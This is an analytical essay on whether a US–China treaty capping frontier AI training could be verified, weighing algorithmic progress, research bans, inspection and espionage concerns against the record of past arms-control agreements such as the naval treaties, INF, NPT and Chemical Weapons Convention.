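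Daley points out that if inspectors discover a training run only after the cheat has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips to report on training as it happens. That would help with declared chips, but a cheat would be unlikely to connect its secret ones.

The table may also overstate how long cheating would take. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with so little compute that 10,000 chips could have trained it in 17 days. But Moonshot AI was following other developers, which a secret project trying to surpass every existing model could not do.

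### How better algorithms erode the limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as researchers find better methods. The time for any particular saving is

years = log(total saving) / log(saving per year)

At a threefold reduction a year, the compute needed for a given result falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. If the true rate were sixfold, that would take 2.6 years. The table shows how such gains would affect an attempt to match what a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations achieves today, using 10,000 chips at a secret site.

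| Years after the treaty begins | Time needed at 3x a year | Time needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 161 days | 40 days |
| 4 | 18 days | 1 day |

Inspectors who could reliably find such a site within a year would be fast enough when the treaty began but far too slow two years later. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design used in almost all leading language models today, alone cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

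That is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions slowed the rate to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold reduction in the compute needed for training would take about 11 years instead of four. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and after 20 years at 1.5-fold a year, training would need about 3,300 times less compute. By then 16 H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, could match today's run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about nine months.

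One response would be to lower the treaty's limits. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower after that would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Enforcing lower limits would also mean finding smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues say groups of fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult to find. They also think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers, even if the treaty couldn't work without it.

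The length of the halt depends largely on the research ban, which is also the hardest part to check. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and work as auditors inside some organisations. Only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier work today, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, know the basics. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret research effort but accept that a few people with ordinary computers could go unnoticed.

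AI can also improve without more training. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities by using more computing power to answer a question, so he regards training compute as a useful measure only for the near future. The draft lets people run existing models freely, partly because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Models have improved considerably since then. If today's models can speed up that research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

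### An AI equivalent of tonnage

The R Street Institute objects that AI has no measure comparable to the naval tonnage that governments limited in 1922. It says that counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in a way that tracks ability is nearly impossible, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

The draft counts chips and the operations they perform, not parameters. A building with 100,000 chips is about as easy to see as a battleship in a dockyard. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit computing instead.

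Tonnage was a substitute too, since it didn't measure how well a ship could fight. Several navies broke the limits by about 10% without upsetting the balance. The important difference is how fast the substitute goes out of date. A 35,000-ton ship in 1936 was better than one in 1922, but not a hundred times better. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run of fixed size improves about a hundredfold in four years. R Street is therefore wrong that there is nothing to count, but anyone who relied on the count would have to keep revising it. Its point about research is stronger, because the draft's answer depends mostly on interviews and informers.

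### The charge that China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants a treaty on AI because it intends to cheat. They expect that courts would make American companies obey the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China, being behind, would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this last argument.

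Scher and colleagues don't assume that China would be honest. They expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips, so their draft gives both the right to collect their own intelligence and to see everything the technical body learns. The example of the legal brief and the fraudulent email concerns how people use a model, whereas the draft mainly limits the training of new ones, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was writing to check that nobody was training a new one.

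Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on some of the methods they dismiss. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including rented ones and "the chips already in the wild". American officials would then have to know where the chips are and who is using them, without any help from Beijing. Their evidence that enforcement is leaky, such as fraud charges in Singapore in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, counts against their plan as well as the treaty. Tracking would probably be easier if China had agreed to it, but a treaty would also require the United States to stop, so the same leak would harm the United States more.

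A government that expects superintelligence to bring it dominance might accept a high risk of being caught cheating. Scher and colleagues reply that no government would want to win a race that is likely to kill its own people, but this danger deters cheating only if both governments believe in it.

### Monitoring and spying

Daley gives examples of what a rival could learn from monitoring an AI agreement. A regular report on how busy a country's chips are could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable the country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and wait for a better AI system to analyse it. He describes a loop in which a government restricts access because it fears spying, the missing information makes its rival more suspicious, and the rival demands even closer access. Better analysis can make this worse, because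 it lets inspectors learn more from the same data.

Inspections can be designed to reveal fewer secrets. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both countries would examine before installation and that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty forbids inspectors from taking data out of a building and allows lighter checks at military sites. American and Russian inspectors similarly counted warheads under covers that hid the design.

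But counting covered warheads is much easier than checking a training run, for which the draft would have developers show inspectors all their code and data. The halt itself would make this disclosure less damaging, because training runs limited to 10²⁴ FLOP and approved techniques should contain few valuable secrets. The remaining secrets would be in the most capable existing models and in military data centres. A rival would also most want to be sure that nothing forbidden was happening there, so lighter checks in those places would leave the most doubt.

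Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept intrusion roughly in proportion to the danger they see. On that view, the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, whatever verification devices exist, unless it comes to see superintelligence as a threat rather than a prize. Even an imperfect device might then be enough.

Daley suggests that experts from both countries start testing monitoring equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. The experts would measure the smallest secret training run the equipment can detect, how quickly it can detect one, and what other information it reveals. Scientists from many countries did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. An AI group would have to work much faster, because the training limit it was testing would go out of date by a factor of three each year, or nine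 after two years.

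## What separates the agreements that held from those that failed

Agreements between rival governments on ships, germs, missiles, nuclear tests, gases and hacking had very different outcomes. In the table, the time before a breach came out starts when the breach began, or when outsiders first observed it, and ends with public proof or an admission. If there was neither, it ends with a public accusation.

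| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What they kept | Time before a breach came out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Large warships | Each country's reports, and attachés | Numbers of battleships, though many ships were about 10% too heavy | About 5 years for an Italian cruiser | Japan gave notice |
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | All nuclear tests | Sensors abroad | Everything, for almost three years | None, since the Soviet Union tested openly | The Soviet Union resumed with almost no warning |
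| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Sensors abroad | The main promise | No known secret test | In force |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Germ weapons | No inspections | Most members complied, but the Soviet Union did not | 17 years after the ban took effect | In force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | Nearly everything, except for one Soviet radar | 6 years | The United States left in 2002 |
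| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium-range missiles | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | Both sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but Russia later built a banned one | 6 years to the accusation, 17 to the wreckage | The United States left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC-11 and similar gases | Each country's reports, and air samples | Most of it, apart from illegal factories, many in eastern China | About 6 years | In force |
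| Test moratoria since the 1990s | All nuclear tests | Sensors abroad | No proven test by the United States, Russia or China | An alleged Chinese test in 2020 is still unproved | Continuing |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces | Satellites, shared data, and inspectors until 2020 | The limits, or very nearly, but Russia stopped inspections | None, since Russia refused openly | Expired in 2026 |
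| Hacking pledge, 2015 | Theft of trade secrets | No agreed method | Hacking fell for two or three years | 3 years to the accusation | The United States treats it as broken |

Five of these agreements ended on a definite date, and an alleged secret breach contributed to the end of only one of them, the INF Treaty. Hidden breaches usually took five or six years to come out, whether the evidence came from a shipyard, a satellite or an air sample.

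### Muddle and deliberate cheating

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually sign treaties intending to keep them. They argued that states usually fall short because the wording is unclear, because they lack the money or the control over their own citizens to comply, or because the required changes take longer than planned. On this view, clarifying the rules and helping these states comply makes more sense than punishing them.

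Some cases fit this explanation. Beijing seems to have lacked control over small foam makers. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years after its final deadline, largely because safe disposal was slow and people living near the sites fought plans to burn the weapons. Hardly anyone thought it was cheating. Talking can also clear up confusion. In the 1970s, for example, the United States put large shelters over missile silos it was rebuilding. The Soviet Union complained that they blocked its satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

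The most serious breaches were deliberate. No misreading of a treaty could explain Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program. Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Soviet planners apparently knew that their radar was in an illegal place. Unclear rules sometimes helped a government hide a deliberate breach, as when Russia divided its tests of the 9M729 missile so that each might look legal. A government that finds a breach where the rules are unclear therefore can't assume that it was an honest mistake.

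Chayes and Chayes were writing about treaties of every kind, and they accepted that some violations are deliberate. They could be right about most treaty breaches and still fail to explain the few that matter most between military rivals.

### What a promise costs each side

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied to this view by warning that high compliance may only show that states had promised little. They called a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. A deeper treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

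The cases support the point about punishment well. The naval treaties and the INF Treaty were both deep, since governments scrapped ships and missiles they could have used. Both held for years, and a government that cheated had to expect its rival to build more of the same weapon. The biological weapons ban carried no such threat.

That ban was shallow for the United States, which had already given up its germ weapons, but deep for the Soviet Union. Depth can also change over time. The ABM Treaty constrained the United States little until it wanted defences against North Korea, and the naval limits became deeper for Japan once its leaders wanted an empire. Past compliance is therefore a poor guide to what a government will do after its plans change.

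CFC-11 does not fit the theory neatly. The promise required little change from the Chinese government but was expensive for the small firms that had to carry it out, and some of them broke it. Governments would also depend on AI companies to carry out an agreement, and those companies have far more money at stake than the foam makers did.

### When inspection is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off between openness and security stops many agreements before anyone signs them. A deal is possible only if

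least access that would reassure the rival ≤ most access the host can safely give

Daley explains that the problem is worst when a state can't see enough from outside and inspectors must enter sites where forbidden and permitted work happen together. The missile agreements of the 1970s avoided this problem, but the proposed inspections for biological weapons did not.

A country that admits weapons inspectors risks exposing itself to spying and attack. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi military sites hours after United Nations weapons inspectors had left the country. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Putin cited a similar danger when he suspended New START in 2023, saying that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect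 them.

But inspectors did visit American and Russian missile bases for years, partly because they learned little beyond the number of warheads. Large arsenals also make access safer, because a country with missiles hidden at sea risks less by showing a rival its silos. And the trade-off can't explain why Japan left the naval treaties or the United States left the ABM Treaty, since none of those treaties had inspectors. It better explains why governments never sign certain agreements than why they leave ones they have signed.

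Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines which technologies make this problem worst. If outsiders can't tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, they have to inspect it closely. If the technology is also deeply mixed into the economy or the armed forces, close inspection reveals a great deal about those too. An agreement is least likely when both are true. Daley repeats their comparison between a missile silo, which is easy to recognise and has no other use, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

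Battleships, missile silos and biological weapons fit this pattern. The Russian 9M729 missile partly fits, because its canister looked much like that of a permitted missile. Chemical weapons fit poorly, because many of their ingredients are common in industry, yet chemical companies accept inspectors. The U.S. State Department notes that American plants handling certain chemicals above set amounts must declare their activities and admit inspectors. Governments accepted these rules partly because few of them still wanted chemical weapons.

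### How much governments want the weapon

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that success depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. A limit is desirable when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, governments can obey it and check on each other, and few countries need to agree. They draw on earlier studies by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

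In their 2022 survey of past attempts, Scharre and Lamberth identify nine sets of agreements meant at least partly to prevent or limit an arms race, and rate seven as successful or generally successful. But the seven include bans on putting weapons in Antarctica or on the moon and on using man-made storms or floods as weapons, which few governments badly wanted to do. Only three of the nine capped forces that rivals relied on: the naval treaties, the limits on long-range nuclear weapons, and a 1990 treaty on tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. The survey rated the nuclear limits successful, but the last of them has since expired. Russia left the European treaty in November 2023, and the United States suspended it a month later.

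Some of the ratings are also generous. The biological weapons ban, for example, is rated "generally successful, with some exceptions", when one of the exceptions was Biopreparat. And the theory can become circular if we judge how much a government valued a weapon by whether it gave the weapon up.

Still, military value explains more of the outcomes in the table than any other factor. It explains the most when combined with the fear that a rival will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. In peacetime too, most of the limits that lasted were ones that each side could check from outside and could break in response if the other did. They ended when one side wanted what they banned more than it feared the response.

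### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reached a bleaker conclusion from much more evidence. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

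The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale:

Z = estimated effect / its margin of uncertainty (the standard error)

If a treaty seems to have raised trade by 6%, with a standard error of 3%, Z is 2. Dividing by the standard error makes different kinds of results comparable, but Z also rises with the amount of data. A tiny effect measured across thousands of trading relationships can have a higher Z than a large effect seen in ten countries.

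Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they provided for enforcement, such as fines or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups of countries also seemed to do better.

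Very little of this concerns arms control between rivals. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. The research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarian matters and trade as examples of fields to compare, but not security. Treaties on major weapons are also hard to study with statistics, because few countries have the weapons and those countries hide what they are doing.

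The result on transparency is particularly hard to apply. Exposing a government that tortures prisoners may change little, because other governments won't respond by torturing their own. A government can respond to a rival's extra missiles by building more itself, but it has to know about them. Similarly, a country that raises its tariffs can expect others to raise theirs. This reciprocity might explain why trade treaties worked even without formal enforcement, though the review didn't test this.

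The finding on enforcement also does not prove that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects around signing than after ratification, and none once a treaty took legal force. They suggest that negotiating itself changes behaviour, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

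### Third countries and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind a third country that could build the same AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best guide to how other countries might react. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they could have civilian nuclear power.

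When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Nearly all the other countries that promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons have apparently kept that promise.

It's hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that governments hide their nuclear programmes and few countries have built a bomb, so reclassifying a handful of cases can reverse a statistical result. Countries that didn't want the bomb also had the least reason to refuse the treaty. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, American pressure did much to stop South Korea's programme, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the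 treaty. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless repeat the common view that the NPT rolled back or contained these three programmes, as well as those in Libya and Iran.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that early nuclear inspections repeatedly missed secret sites because inspectors focused on sites that governments had declared. Iraq used such secret sites to come close to building a bomb. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and 142 countries had brought it into force by the end of 2024. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger system, though the record would not include undetected failures.

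North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation isn't enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The next year it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it had only one more day to wait. The State Department says it was already violating the treaty by then. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and probably has about 50 warheads today, despite the sanctions the United Nations imposed after the test. South Korea and Japan could have built their own bombs but did not, largely because the United States promises to defend them.

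Iran stayed in the NPT. It accepted tighter limits under a 2015 deal and began to exceed them in 2019, the year after the United States abandoned the deal. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. In 2026 Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. The NPT review conference ended that May without a final document because members disagreed over how to address the war and Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail.

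A government comparing the two might conclude that it's safer to leave the treaty and finish a bomb quickly than to stay in without one. Some countries gave up their programmes and weren't attacked, but that conclusion could still appeal to a government that already feels threatened.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even while building thousands of their own, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depended heavily on that shared interest. The treaty suggests that most countries would accept a limit on AI if the two strongest powers backed it, though a few might refuse. Most could not build frontier models anyway and would want access to chips.

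### Chemical weapons and the unused inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and has 193 members. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile on 7 July 2023, and international inspectors confirmed its destruction.

Declared weapons are easier to deal with than hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some back and went on using gas. Scharre and Lamberth point out that its president, Bashar al-Assad, was attacking his own people, who couldn't retaliate with chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations team that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The next year, the convention's members got around the veto by voting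 to let their own organisation identify attackers. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the organisation said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, several times the number he had declared.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it takes three-quarters of the 41 countries on the executive council to stop one. No member is known to have demanded one, though the United States has accused Russia, Iran and others of violations. A government might hesitate because it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or because the accused country could demand an inspection in return.

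This record suggests that challenge inspections under the draft AI treaty might be rare even if the United States and China gave up their vetoes.

### Three AI promises on the same scale

| | Incident channel | Ban on one military use | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side gives up | Almost nothing | Little now, but more if AI wins battles | Its chance of a decisive lead |
| Whether the rival can see a breach | Only if it discovers the incident itself | Seldom | Large sites yes, small sites and research often not |
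| Mixing with civilian AI | Doesn't matter much | Moderate | Very deep |
| Response in kind | Stop reporting incidents | Use the same weapon | Resume training |
| Need for other countries | None | Little at first | Great within a few years |
| Closest earlier case | Warnings of missile launches | Bans on gas and blinding lasers | Limits on warships, plus the ban on germ weapons |

An incident channel requires the least commitment. Promises to exchange warnings can outlast cooperation on limits, probably because both sides want to avoid starting a war by mistake. The United States kept warning Russia of missile launches and large bomber exercises after their cooperation on limits had ended. Lamberth and Scharre suggest building on a 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet warships at sea, and extending it to uncrewed vessels. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss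 close calls, even in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible. But companies cause many AI incidents, so a government may not learn of one in time to report it.

A ban on one military use could be anywhere from easy to nearly impossible to uphold, depending on its wording. Lamberth and Scharre find that total bans have survived wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some situations. They also think it's easier to ban something before armies depend on it. But a rival can't see what software a drone is running, and the owner can change the software after inspectors leave. They therefore suggest banning something visible, such as all small armed drones, whatever their software. That would be easier to check but would require armies to give up a weapon they value. The existing promise on nuclear weapons, by contrast, is easy to keep but almost impossible to check.

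A cap on AI training combines the hardest features of several cases. Data centers are as visible as battleships, but outsiders can't tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, and research into better training methods is as easy to hide as biological weapons research. Several of the breaches in the first table took about six years to expose. If researchers keep cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, it would fall more than 700-fold in that time.

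Baker is more hopeful. He argues that with enough preparation, including secure ways to check what chips have done, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He points out that every strong system of nuclear inspection grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA started with research reactors and only later covered every nuclear facility in a country. This is a good argument for starting with modest inspections, but Baker doesn't address whether governments would want a limit on AI training in the first place.

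According to Daley, a deeper difference is that some nuclear agreements lasted partly because each side accepted that it could not protect itself from the other's weapons, while a government that thinks AI could give it a permanent lead has no similar reason to accept a limit. A rival's threat to resume training would also do less to deter that government from breaking the agreement, because it would expect to win before the rival caught up.
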